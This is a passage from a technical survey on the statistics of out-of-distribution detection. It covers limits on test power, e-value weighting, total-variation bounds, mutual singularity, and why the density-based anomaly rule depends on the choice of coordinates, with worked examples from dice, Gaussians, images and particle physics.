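But a test's power against the sensor stuck at c is f(c), the probability that it flags c. The lowest value of f cannot exceed its average over the interval, which is α, so the guaranteed power is again no better than chance. Larsson and colleagues use the same pair of hypotheses with the null and alternative swapped. Kraft's theorem does not apply because point masses and the uniform distribution have no suitable common base measure.

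Their main result removes this requirement. It replaces each hull with a larger set. A distribution Q belongs to the larger set if, for any finite list of tests, some mixture in the hull gives each test on the list almost the same probability of flagging an input as Q does. The distance between these larger sets gives the largest possible gap for any two families. In the sensor example, the larger set contains P, so the distance drops from 1 to 0. For any finite list of tests, each test on the list flags some mixture of stuck sensors, the same one for the whole list, about as often as it flags P. The mixture has to depend on the list, since a test that flags exactly the values at which one mixture's sensors are stuck separates that mixture from P perfectly. This matters for out-of-distribution detection because "any other distribution" includes distributions without densities.

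### The same averaging with an unknown P

Kraft's theorem is symmetric in the null hypothesis and the alternative, so averaging also limits tests when P is uncertain and Q is known. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to university software that judges from one essay whether a student or a language model wrote it. The assessor can sample the model's output but does not know how the individual student writes, so the null hypothesis is a family of distributions, one per student.

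A detector's average false positive rate over a group of students equals its false positive rate on an essay by a randomly chosen member, so it is at least the detector's power minus the total variation distance between the group's pooled writing and the model's output. In Garland's illustration, 10% of students write within distance 0.05 of the model's output, and the detector catches 80% of generated essays. It must then falsely flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest essays, or 750 at a university where 10,000 students each submit one. Garland chose these values to show the form of the trade-off, and nobody has measured the true distances.

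If the university instead demands a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the closest student's writing is at distance 0.05 from the model's output, the detector can catch at most 6% of generated essays. By the convex-hull theorem, the true limit may be lower, because a mixture of several students' writing can be closer to that output than any one student's.

### No test dominates another

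Tests can be compared by guaranteed power or by a weaker requirement called dominance. One test dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. A test is admissible if no other test of the same level dominates it. A *uniformly most powerful* test has the highest power against every alternative, but when there are several alternatives, such a test exists only in special settings (*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, 2025).

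McCormack gives an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, which are equally likely under P. One alternative gives them probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the other gives them 3/4, 0 and 1/4. Flagging a is the best test of size 1/3 against both, with power 3/4. At larger sizes, the builder has to choose which alternative to favor. At size 2/3, flagging a and b has power 1 against the first alternative and 3/4 against the second, and flagging a and c reverses these figures.

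If every Q is a possible alternative, one test of size α can dominate another only if the two agree on almost every input from P. Let f and g be tests of size α, and suppose g has at least as much power as f against every Q. Let D be the set of inputs that f flags with higher probability than g does. If D had positive probability under P, then P restricted to D would be an alternative against which f has more power than g, which contradicts the assumption. So g flags almost every input from P with at least the probability that f does. But both tests flag inputs from P with average probability α, so their probabilities must be equal on almost all of them.

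The two tests can therefore differ only on a set of inputs to which P gives probability zero. The main case is flagging everything outside the support of P, such as a seven from a six-sided die, which does not raise the false-alarm rate.

For continuous distributions, some sets inside the support also have probability zero, such as the diagonal line in the Gaussian example. Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019), in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, show how this affects a normal model that allows a variance of zero. Any ordinary test can also flag one more exact value c without raising its false-alarm rate, which increases its power if the data always equal c. The same change can be made again with another value, so the test can always be improved.

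Goeman and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all the distributions agree on which events have probability zero. In their definition, one test improves on another if it flags everything the other flags and sometimes more. Under their assumption, every test with size exactly α is admissible, meaning that no other test at level α improves on it, because flagging anything more would raise the size above α.

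Admissibility is a very weak requirement here. With P = N(0,1), a test that flags only values within 0.063 of zero has size 0.05, and no test dominates it if every Q is allowed as an alternative. Yet it flags the most typical inputs and accepts a value of 50. Its power against N(2,1) is about 0.007, compared with 0.52 for the two-sided test.

The builder may still have reason to prefer one of the two tests. If the builder limits the alternatives to N(2,1) and N(−2,1), the two-sided test dominates the other. The builder may also keep every alternative but consider some more likely or more harmful. Suppose 90% of past faults in the number-printing machine left it stuck on a number from 1 to 5. If future faults follow the same pattern, flagging these five numbers detects 90% of them, whereas random flagging of the same size detects 5%. Random flagging still has more power against each of the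 other 95 alternatives, so neither test dominates, but few operators would choose random flagging.

### Choosing the weights

A builder with such priorities can put them into the test statistic. Give each alternative a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and average the likelihood ratios:

E(x) = w₁q₁(x)/p(x) + … + wₙqₙ(x)/p(x).

If the alternatives have positive density only where P does, each ratio has mean 1 under P, and so does E. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches 1/α or more with probability at most α, because otherwise those values alone would push the mean above 1. A test that flags x when E(x) ≥ 1/α therefore has size at most α for any choice of weights. Ramdas and Wang call a non-negative statistic with mean at most 1 under the null hypothesis an *e-value*.

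No term in the sum is negative, so E(x) is at least wᵢ times the likelihood ratio for alternative i. In the worst case, spreading the weights multiplies the evidence for alternative i by wᵢ. An alternative with weight 0.01 may therefore need a likelihood ratio of 2,000 for E(x) to reach 20, the threshold for α = 0.05.

In the 100-cell example, the likelihood ratio for alternative i is 100 in cell i and 0 elsewhere. Equal weights of 0.01 give E = 0.01 × 100 = 1 in every cell, so no printed number is evidence for or against P. Weights of 0.2 on five cells give E = 20 in those cells and 0 in the others. The test with α = 0.05 then flags exactly those five cells and has size 0.05.

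Ramdas and Wang also show that an e-value that never exceeds 1/α corresponds to exactly one test of level α, which flags x with probability α × E(x). With weights of 0.1 on ten cells, E is 10 in each cell, below the threshold of 1/α = 20, but flagging these cells with probability 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 gives the best guarantee in the table for ten candidates. As long as no weight exceeds 0.2, the power against alternative i is 5wᵢ, so choosing the weights divides a total power of 5 among the alternatives.

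Markov's inequality is often conservative. For N(2,1) and N(−2,1) with weight 0.5 each, E reaches 20 only beyond ±2.84, so the test has size 0.0045 and power 0.20. A builder who knows P can compute the threshold that gives size 0.05, which produces the two-sided test at ±1.96, with power 0.52. The Markov threshold is more useful when the exact distribution of E is hard to calculate.

Taking the largest likelihood ratio instead of the average does not avoid the loss from weighting. In the 100-cell example, the largest ratio is 100 for every printed number, so a threshold of 20 would flag every input from P. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) cites a result by Vovk and Wang that weighted averaging is the only admissible way to merge e-values that may depend on each other in any way.

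A test based on the largest likelihood ratio can do worse than chance, even with a corrected threshold. In *On likelihood ratio tests*, Lehmann (2006) takes P uniform between 0 and 1 and two mirror-image alternatives with densities f(x) and f(1 − x). If f rises steeply at first and then levels off, the largest ratio is highest near the two ends, but the average ratio is highest in the middle. For f(x) = 1.5√x and size 0.05, flagging the two ends has power 0.041 against each alternative, compared with 0.05 for flagging at random and 0.053 for flagging the middle.

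Lehmann proves that, in such symmetric problems, the equal average gives the highest power among all tests that treat the two sides alike. Without symmetry, he notes, the method is not uniquely defined, and someone has to choose the weights. The choice matters most for alternatives with low weights. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) limits misleading evidence in favour of P by showing that if the input comes from the weighted mixture, E is at most β with probability at most β. This limit does not hold for every alternative in the mixture. Suppose five cells have weights of 0.1998 each and a sixth has a weight of 0.001. An input from the sixth alternative always gives E = 0.1, which favours P ten to one.

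Giving every alternative some weight does not solve this problem. Algorithmic information theory has a "universal" test, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines as one that matches every other test in a very broad class up to a constant factor. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* interprets such a test as a likelihood ratio between P and one fixed alternative. That alternative gives an input x a probability of about 2 to the power −K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

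The constant does not depend on the input, but it differs from test to test and can be very large. In a weighted mixture, an alternative with a weight of one in a million may need a likelihood ratio of 20 million before E reaches 20, and a single input may never give a ratio that high. If P is the universal distribution, the universal test gives no significant evidence against it on any input, just as the test with equal weights gives none in the 100 cells.

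## What remains impossible when the in-distribution is known exactly?

Suppose the builder knows both P and the alternative Q exactly. A test can still make two kinds of error. It can flag an input from P, which is a false positive, or accept an input from Q, which is a miss. The miss rate is 1 minus the power. For every test,

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P,Q).

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this bound and shows that the likelihood ratio test that flags x when q(x) ≥ p(x) attains it.

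The right-hand side is the area under the lower of the two density curves, or the overlap between the distributions. The fair die and the loaded die from the first section have a TV of 1/3, so their overlap is 2/3. We can therefore describe each die as a mixture that behaves like the same shared die two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third, the fair die shows a number from one to five and the loaded die shows a six. Flagging a roll of the shared die is an error if the fair die produced it, and accepting it is an error if the loaded die did. The errors on the shared part add up to 2/3, so the false positive rate and the miss rate must total at least that much. Flagging every six gives exactly 2/3, with a false positive rate of 1/6 and a miss rate of 1/2.

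For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the density curves cross at 1. Flagging everything above 1 gives a false positive rate of 0.16 and a miss rate of 0.16, which add up to 0.32, or 1 − 0.68. If half the inputs come from each distribution, the test is wrong on 16% of them, and no other test is wrong less often. A test limited to size 0.05 has a larger total error, because its miss rate is at least 0.36.

The best threshold also depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are. If only one input in a hundred comes from N(2,1), the test with the fewest errors flags inputs above 3.30. It misses 90% of the inputs from N(2,1), and its error rate of 0.0095 is barely lower than the 0.01 from never flagging anything. Samples from P contain no information about this proportion. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) considers the case where P and Q overlap, and the available rules include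 one that makes no errors on P and another that makes none on Q. It proves that no algorithm trained only on samples from P can then approach the lowest possible error for every proportion, even if there is only one possible Q.

Overlap limits the AUROC too. The likelihood ratio gives the highest power at every size, so, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out, it also gives the highest AUROC. At size α, its power is at most α + TV and at most 1. The area under that limit is

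1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives this expression as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper bound. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) it equals 0.95, while the best test has an AUROC of 0.92.

### When perfect detection is possible

The bound allows perfect detection only if TV is 1. Zhang and colleagues state a different condition. In their Proposition 2, every test has a non-zero probability of error if Q places positive probability on the support of P.

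The proposition implies that every test makes errors, but the paper's own example R contradicts this. R lies on a diagonal line inside the support of the two-dimensional Gaussian P, and a test that flags only points on that line detects R perfectly.

The mistake in the proof is assuming that a perfect test must accept every point in the support of P. A test has no false positives if the region it flags has probability zero under P, and such a region can lie inside the support.

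Perfect detection of Q is impossible exactly when P and Q are not *mutually singular*. Two distributions are mutually singular if some set has probability 0 under one and probability 1 under the other. If a set has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, flagging the inputs in it detects Q perfectly. Conversely, if a test detects Q perfectly, the inputs it always flags form such a set. *Approximation Theorems Related to the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2010) states that mutual singularity is equivalent to a total variation (TV) distance of 1. It also gives an example of discrete distributions that converge to the standard normal while staying at a TV distance of 1 from it, because a discrete distribution and one with a density are always mutually singular.

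Proposition 2 does hold when P and Q both have densities relative to the same base measure and "support" means the region where the density is positive. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* defines overlap this way, requiring both densities to be positive on a set with positive measure. R has no density relative to area, because all of its probability lies on the diagonal. If we use the average of P and R as the base measure, P has density 2 off the diagonal and 0 on it, while R has density 0 off the diagonal and 2 on it. The two densities are never positive at the same point, so P and R do not overlap under this definition.

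The proposition also holds for discrete inputs, including digital images, because any input that both distributions can produce has positive probability under each. But the unavoidable error may be tiny. In the earlier example of 100 fair coin tosses and a machine that always produces heads, the best test's two error rates add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. N(0,1) and N(20,1) both have the whole number line as their support, yet the best test's total error is about 10⁻²³. How well a test can do depends on TV, and we can infer little about TV from overlapping supports alone.

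Perfect detection of mutually singular distributions can be an artefact of an idealised model. As Root recounts in *Singular Gaussian Measures in Detection Theory*, Slepian pointed out in 1958 that, under the Gaussian model then used for detecting signals in noise, two random waveforms with different known statistics are almost always perfectly distinguishable from a finite recording. This seemed to contradict common sense about real equipment. Root agreed that a well-posed detection problem should not have such an answer, though he declined to make the principle precise.

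A small amount of noise often removes the singularity. Suppose P is N(0,1) and a faulty sensor always reports exactly 0. A test that flags only 0 makes no errors. If the faulty readings instead vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the TV drops from 1 to 0.973, and the two error rates of any test must add up to at least 0.027.

### Why a wrong model can detect better than the true one

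Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong model of P can make the low-density rule work better against a particular Q. If Q has positive density everywhere, define a model with density

p̂(x) = p(x) / (C q(x)),

where C is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The model's density is low exactly where q(x)/p(x) is high. Flagging low values of p̂ is therefore the likelihood ratio test for Q.

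A fair die shows how large the difference can be. Its true model gives every face probability 1/6, so a rule that flags low-probability outcomes cannot rank one face above another, and its AUROC is 0.5 against any die. For a loaded die that shows a six half the time, the formula gives a model that assigns probability 1/26 to a six and 5/26 to each other face. This model describes a fair die poorly, but it makes a six the least probable outcome, so the rule flags sixes first and its AUROC rises to 2/3, the best possible value.

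The construction works only if the integral of p(x)/q(x) is finite, as Zhang and colleagues note. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) the integral is infinite, because the ratio grows without limit as x decreases. Ordinary wrong models can still come close to the optimal test. For example, a builder who believes that P is N(−1,1) could flag the inputs farthest from −1, using a threshold that flags 5% of inputs from the true P.

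| Model used to rank inputs | Power against N(2,1) | AUROC against N(2,1) | Power against N(−2,1) | AUROC against N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, N(0,1) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Wrong model, N(−1,1) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The wrong model matches the best possible test to two decimals when the alternative is N(2,1), but it performs exactly at chance when the alternative is N(−2,1). N(0,1) and N(−2,1) are mirror images around −1, so distances from −1 have the same distribution under both.

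This construction does not help anyone build a better detector, because computing p(x)/q(x) requires Q, and a builder who knows both densities can apply the likelihood ratio test directly. No wrong model can beat that test. The true model does worse in these examples only because the builder uses it with a fixed rule of flagging low density, which does not suit the alternative. The wrong model's error happens to compensate for that rule, but it can make detection worse for another Q. For example, if the alternative is a die that shows a one with probability 1/2 and each other face with probability 1/10, the distorted die model has an AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.5 for the true model.

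The constructed model can differ from P without being strictly better, contrary to a further claim by Zhang and colleagues, because different models can rank inputs in the same order. If P and Q are normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, the formula gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4/3. Both P and the constructed model flag the inputs farthest from zero, so they give identical tests. The true density is also optimal when Q is uniform, as Scott and Blanchard pointed out, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this result to the detector's representation space.

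Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong model also has no advantage when the supports of P and Q are disjoint. The true density is then zero for every input from Q and positive for every input from P, so a threshold on it separates them perfectly. Mutual singularity does not guarantee perfect separation, since P and R are mutually singular but the true log-density has an AUROC of 0.5 against R.

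### An experiment with a known in-distribution

Testing this on images requires a P whose density is known, and nobody knows the true density of a collection of photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined P as the output distribution of a GLOW model pretrained on CIFAR-10 photographs. GLOW can both generate images and compute their densities, and this GLOW is by definition a perfect model of P.

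They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second GLOW on them. The second model had a quarter as many of the layers that transform the image, and they deliberately stopped its training after 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Q was CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Both detectors flagged images with low density, and they used another 10,000 images from P for the evaluation.

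| Model used by the detector | Bits per dimension on images from P | AUROC against CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GLOW (the true P) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Smaller GLOW | 3.67 | 0.98 |

Bits per dimension is the negative log-density of an image divided by its number of pixel values, so lower figures mean a better fit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 0.22 is about 680 bits per image. The smaller model gave lower densities to images from both sources, but the drop was greater for the faces, so their scores overlapped less with those of images from P. The share of pairs in which a face looked more typical than an image from P fell from about 4% to 2%.

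The improvement is small and comes from one smaller model and one alternative. It shows that a worse model can detect a particular Q better, but gives no reason to expect the same with other alternatives. The smaller model learned nothing about faces, so it detected them better only by luck.

The pretrained GLOW gives every CelebA image a positive density, from which Zhang and colleagues infer that P and CelebA overlap. The positive density shows that the faces lie in the support of P, but, as with the diagonal, a different test might still separate the two almost perfectly. The AUROC of 0.96 is a limit of the low-density rule with this P, and the best possible AUROC for the pair is unknown. This result also does not settle whether real image collections overlap.

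### What a better model of P can remove

If the builder knows Q, we can put a limit on the damage from a wrong model of P. Let P̂ be the model, with density p̂, and let the test flag x when q(x) > p̂(x). Then

false positive rate + miss rate ≤ [1 − TV(P,Q)] + 2 TV(P,P̂).

The gap between the flagged region's probabilities under Q and P̂ is TV(P̂,Q), the largest gap any region can have. By the triangle inequality, this gap is at least TV(P,Q) − TV(P,P̂). Measuring false positives under the true P instead of P̂ can reduce the gap by at most another TV(P,P̂).

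The second term goes to zero as the model improves, but the first does not change. For example, suppose the builder knows Q is N(2,1) but believes P has mean 0.5 when its true mean is 0. The test then flags inputs above 1.25 instead of 1, and its total error is 0.33. A perfect model of P would lower this only to 0.32.

When Q is unknown, a better model of P corrects the false positive rate, but it may raise or lower the power against a given alternative. Suppose P is N(0,1), but a builder believes the mean is 0.5 and flags anything more than 1.96 away from 0.5. The false positive rate is 0.08, and the total error (false positive rate plus miss rate) against N(2,1) is 0.76. With the correct mean, these figures fall to 0.05 and 0.53. Against N(−2,1), however, the same correction raises the total error from 0.37 to 0.53.

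Once P is known exactly, more data from P cannot reduce the 0.53 sum of the false positive and miss rates. Knowing that the alternative is N(2,1) would reduce the sum to 0.41 at the same false positive rate, because the test could then reject only in the upper tail. Also allowing more false positives would reduce it to 0.32, which is due entirely to the overlap between the two distributions.

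## Why does probability density not settle which inputs are anomalous?

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that flagging the inputs with the lowest density relies on both the distribution P and the coordinates in which the builder records the input.

Defining anomalies as the inputs P rarely produces, say 5% of the time, does not settle which inputs are anomalous, because infinitely many regions fit that description. Under N(0,1), the values beyond ±1.96 have probability 0.05, but so do the values above 1.645 and the values within 0.063 of zero.

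Of all the regions that hold 95% of P, the one with the highest densities has the smallest volume, so choosing a region by density means choosing it by volume. For N(0,1), this region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. But length depends on the scale the builder uses to measure the input.

### How density changes with coordinates

Let the input be the time t, in seconds, between two clicks of a Geiger counter, and let P be the exponential distribution with density exp(−t). A second builder records x = √t instead. Both records contain the same information because each number determines the other.

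The densities differ, however. A narrow interval of width dt around t has probability p(t) dt. A map f changes the width of the interval to |f′(t)| dt but leaves its probability alone, so

density at f(t) = p(t) / |f′(t)|.

Stretching an interval lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. With several coordinates, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces |f′(t)| as the factor by which the map multiplies small volumes.

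For x = √t, the formula gives the density 2x exp(−x²). The density of t is highest at zero, but the density of x is zero there and peaks at x = 0.71, which corresponds to half a second. The low-density test of size 0.05 therefore flags times above 3.00 seconds when it uses t, and times above 3.13 or below 0.006 seconds when it uses x. If a faulty counter always clicks again within 0.005 seconds, the test using x always flags it, while the test using t never does.

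In *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, Heinrich used the same substitution to warn particle physicists against judging a fit by the value of its likelihood. He wrote that the statistic can be "more or less anything at all" because the analyst is free to choose the transformation.

A linear change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking of inputs stays the same (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022, *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*). Examples are changing seconds to minutes, or subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But nonlinear changes can have a large effect, even when they are routine. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated how the scores of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs change when their colours are converted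 from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The score changed by 0.18 bits per dimension for one photograph and by 1.76 for another. For comparison, they cite a model whose average scores for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers differed by 1.07 bits per dimension. A change of colour format can therefore reorder individual images, although 20 photographs do not show how much it would change an AUROC.

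### The principle and three results

Le Lan and Dinh object to this dependence by analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat whether it is stored as a bitmap, a JPEG file or an encrypted file, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should give the same answer for all three. They argue that "anomalous" is likewise a label for the object rather than for the way it is stored. Their principle is that, with unlimited data and capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

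Le Lan and Dinh then show how badly density can violate the principle, starting with coordinates that make P uniform. For N(0,1), this means replacing each x with the probability that a draw from P falls below it. The result is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The values 0 and 4 become 0.5 and 0.99997, with equal density. For an input with several coordinates, the same replacement applies to the first coordinate, then to the second given the first, and so on. If P has positive density on a convex region, this turns P into a uniform distribution on a cube.

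Density is constant in the cube, so no density threshold can rank inputs there. A typicality test accepts all of them, because every log-density equals the average. This is a continuous version of the machine that prints 100 numbers equally often. Physicists knew of this map long before. Heinrich credits it to a 1971 textbook, and *A General Theory of Goodness of Fit in Likelihood Fits* uses it to show that a good fit and a poor one can both have a likelihood of exactly 1.

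The second result is that some coordinates give each input any density one likes. Let s(x) be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last by

z = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt, from 0 to x,

with the other coordinates held fixed. The slope of this map is p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x).

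For N(0,1), let s be 0.1 within 0.063 of zero and 1 everywhere else, smoothed slightly at the jumps to keep it continuous. The map spreads the central 5% of P over a length of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the other 95% over a length of 0.95. On the new scale, the low-density test of size 0.05 flags the values within 0.063 of zero and accepts a value of 50. A typicality test gives the same result, because the average log-density is about −0.12 and the central values have a log-density of −2.30. A builder who can choose the coordinates can therefore give the low-density rule almost any rejection region. Le Lan and Dinh add that a malicious person could use the construction to manipulate a detector's results without changing its model.

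Many generative models convert inputs into coordinates that follow a standard Gaussian, but fixing the distribution this way does not determine which inputs have low density. The third result is that if there are two or more coordinates, then for any two inputs, some continuous, invertible map exchanges them and leaves P unchanged. If one was an inlier and the other an outlier, the map swaps their densities.

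The proof first makes P uniform on a cube and then stretches the cube until a ball around the midpoint of the two inputs fits inside. It then rotates the contents of the ball by an angle that depends on the distance from the midpoint. The angle is 180 degrees at the distance of the two inputs, so they swap places, and it falls to zero at the surface of the ball, so the map stays continuous. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first two steps restores P.

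A cruder map than Le Lan and Dinh's, discontinuous at the origin, shows the effect on the two-dimensional Gaussian. It moves each point along its ray from the origin so that the fraction of P closer to the origin than the point's new position equals the fraction farther out than its old one. The innermost 5% of points, within 0.32 of the origin, change places with the outermost 5%, beyond 2.45. The new coordinates have the same Gaussian distribution as the old ones, but the low-density test now flags the points that used to be in the middle.

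### White, black and dark grey pixels

In another example, Le Lan and Dinh sample the ordinary red, green and blue values of 15,625 pixels from a mixture of three uniform distributions and arrange the pixels in a square picture.

| Colour | Range of each value | Volume | Share of pixels | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black shades | 0 to 10 | 1,000 | 99.89% | 0.000999 |
| White | 255 to 256 | 1 | 0.0999% | 0.000999 |
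| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

Among the pixels that are not dark grey, white has a weight of 1/1001 and black has the remaining 1000/1001. Black is therefore a thousand times as common as white but fills a thousand times the volume, so their densities are equal.

The picture looks like a black square with about 16 white dots. A viewer would call the dots anomalous and would not notice the one or two dark grey pixels. The low-density rule flags the dark grey pixels first and cannot flag the white pixels without also flagging the black ones. Typicality gives the same result.

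The rule reasonably flags dark grey, which is the rarest of the three colours, but it fails by treating white like black. A builder who cared about both rare colours could flag them directly with a size of only 0.0011. A different brightness scale would also work. If we divide values below 10 by ten and subtract 9 from the rest, black fills a volume of 1 and its density rises to about 0.999, while the other two densities stay the same. A density threshold can then flag white and dark grey together.

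### The alternative hidden in the coordinates

A probability density is probability per unit volume, and the base measure defines that volume. An invertible change of coordinates leaves a region's probability the same but can change its volume, and therefore its density.

Flagging inputs with low p(x) is the likelihood ratio test against a uniform alternative, as Scott and Blanchard noted. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates can be uneven in another. Heinrich described the implicit alternative as flat in whatever variables the analyst happened to choose.

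Suppose the faulty Geiger counter's waiting times t never exceed nine seconds. P gives times below 0.006 seconds a probability of 0.006. An alternative uniform in t gives them 0.0007, so such a time is evidence for P. An alternative uniform in √t gives them 0.026, so the same time is evidence against P. Each low-density test is the best one against the alternative that is uniform on its own scale. Against the alternative uniform in t, the test using the density of t has power 0.67 and the test using the density of √t has power 0.65. Against the alternative uniform in √t, their powers are 0.42 and 0.44 respectively.

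*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* conjectures that some change of coordinates always makes the alternative Q uniform, and therefore makes density optimal for detection. If Q has positive density on a convex region that contains the support of P, the conjecture follows from applying Le Lan and Dinh's first construction to Q instead of P. In those coordinates, the density of P becomes p(x)/q(x), the same ratio that Zhang and colleagues used to build their helpful wrong model, but finding the coordinates requires knowing Q.

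### Ratios that do not change

A detector that uses the ratio of two densities, q(x)/p(x), does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant. Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour density ratios, in which q is a background distribution, an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed. The guess may be wrong, but because it is explicit, others can dispute it.

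In practice, the choice of background model can make the result depend on the coordinates again. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of a detector whose background model comes from replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values. Those values are uniform only on the chosen colour scale.

Dauncey and colleagues also found a score that is invariant to changes of coordinates without needing a background distribution. It uses the gradient of a model's log-density with respect to the model's parameters. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-density, but this term does not depend on the parameters, so its gradient is zero. They report that their method beat the typicality test for most combinations of models and image collections. Invariance alone does not guarantee power, though, since flagging inputs at random is also invariant.

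### Coordinates in particle physics

Kasieczka and colleagues examined this problem in the search for unknown particles, where many proposed methods flag collisions with low density under the known physics. In their first test, they drew background events from N(0,1) and signal events from N(1,1). The table gives the exact AUROC for one coordinate under the three scales they compared.

| Recorded quantity | Background density is highest at | AUROC of low density | AUROC of likelihood ratio |
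|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Probability of a draw below x | nowhere (uniform) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| tanh(x + 2) | x ≈ 2 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The third scale compresses large values of x so much that the background density peaks among the signal events, and the low-density rule ranks them as the least suspicious. Kasieczka and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained neural networks on a two-coordinate version. A density model and an autoencoder, which scores events by how badly it reconstructs them, both worked on the first scale, failed on the second and systematically discarded the signal on the third. A classifier that compared pure background with a sample containing 10% signal performed equally well on all three, because it estimates the ratio of the two samples' densities, which does not depend on the scale.

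Kasieczka and colleagues chose those scales to be extreme, but they also tested a routine one on simulated collisions that each produce two jets, or sprays of particles. Physicists describe such events by the masses of the two jets or, because masses vary widely, by their logarithms. Kasieczka and colleagues fitted one density model to the masses and another to the logarithms, then used each to select the 1% of background events with the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the fitted models, since nobody knows the true density.

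They conclude that no coordinates are best in advance and recommend trying several. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) list the problem as an inherent limitation of outlier detection, but they still recommend the approach when a search has neither good reference data nor a way to build a comparison sample, or when it must judge single events as they arrive. Physicists still use it. In *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026) fitted a density to 61 features of real two-jet collisions and examined the least probable events. These differed from the rest mainly in the internal structure of their jets, and the study claims no new physics.

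### Does the principle ask too much?

Under this principle, a recipe that computes a rejection region from P alone must flag every input or none. Take any two inputs and apply the map from the third result, which swaps them and leaves P unchanged. Since P is the same, the recipe must return the same region. But by the principle, the region must also move with the map, so for every such pair it contains both inputs or neither. If the recipe may use chance, it must flag every input with the same probability.

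So no useful detector based only on P can satisfy the principle. The builder has to add information beyond P, and the low-density rule adds a choice of coordinates. The objection to density is then that builders usually don't state this choice, and a builder with good reasons for the coordinates could answer it.

Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for model checking*, give a reason to prefer the scale of the original measurement. Every instrument has finite accuracy, so it records only which small cell a continuous value falls in. If the cells are equally wide, a low density means that the recorded reading was improbable. They therefore measure volume on the original scale and correct for any distortion from later transformations. If the Geiger counter's clock ticks in equal steps, the scale of t is the right one, and taking square roots afterwards doesn't change the result.

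This bases the choice of base measure on a fact about the instrument, which may have little to do with anomalies, just as the way a clock rounds does not show how the counter fails. Le Lan and Dinh argue similarly about images. Manufacturers tuned cameras and film for particular purposes, and dataset builders shrank the pictures in arbitrary ways, so pixel values reflect many decisions made without anomalies in mind. They concede that relabeling discrete outcomes does not change their probabilities, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same outcome, such as how to divide a text into words.

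Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, consider low density a reasonable test for whether a point is an outlier, but unsuitable for deciding which of two distributions it came from. The distinction is useful because inputs from another distribution need not be outliers. But the outlier test still depends on the choice of coordinates, since a wait of a thousandth of a second is an outlier on the scale of √t and one of the most ordinary readings on the scale of t.

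Learned features are a more deliberate choice of coordinates. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* fitted a density to the internal features of an image classifier instead of to pixels. The AUROC was 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as P and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, as Q, and 0.73 with the roles reversed. These features encode prior knowledge about what distinguishes the known classes. Unlike an invertible change of coordinates, extracting them also discards part of the image, so any alternative that differs from P only in the discarded part becomes undetectable.

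Invertible maps do preserve one verdict, that an input lies outside the support of P, because a region with probability zero under P still has probability zero after the transformation. Flagging such inputs therefore satisfies the principle. Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming that P has positive density everywhere, as deep density models usually do. They argue that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make the assumption true, though it is disputed whether real image collections overlap. Noise that small can leave two distributions almost perfectly separable, but the separating region then lies inside the support of P, and density alone does not identify it.

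## Why do generative models rate foreign images as more likely?

For images, the builder has to estimate P with a generative model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that such a model can give foreign images higher densities than its own training images. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

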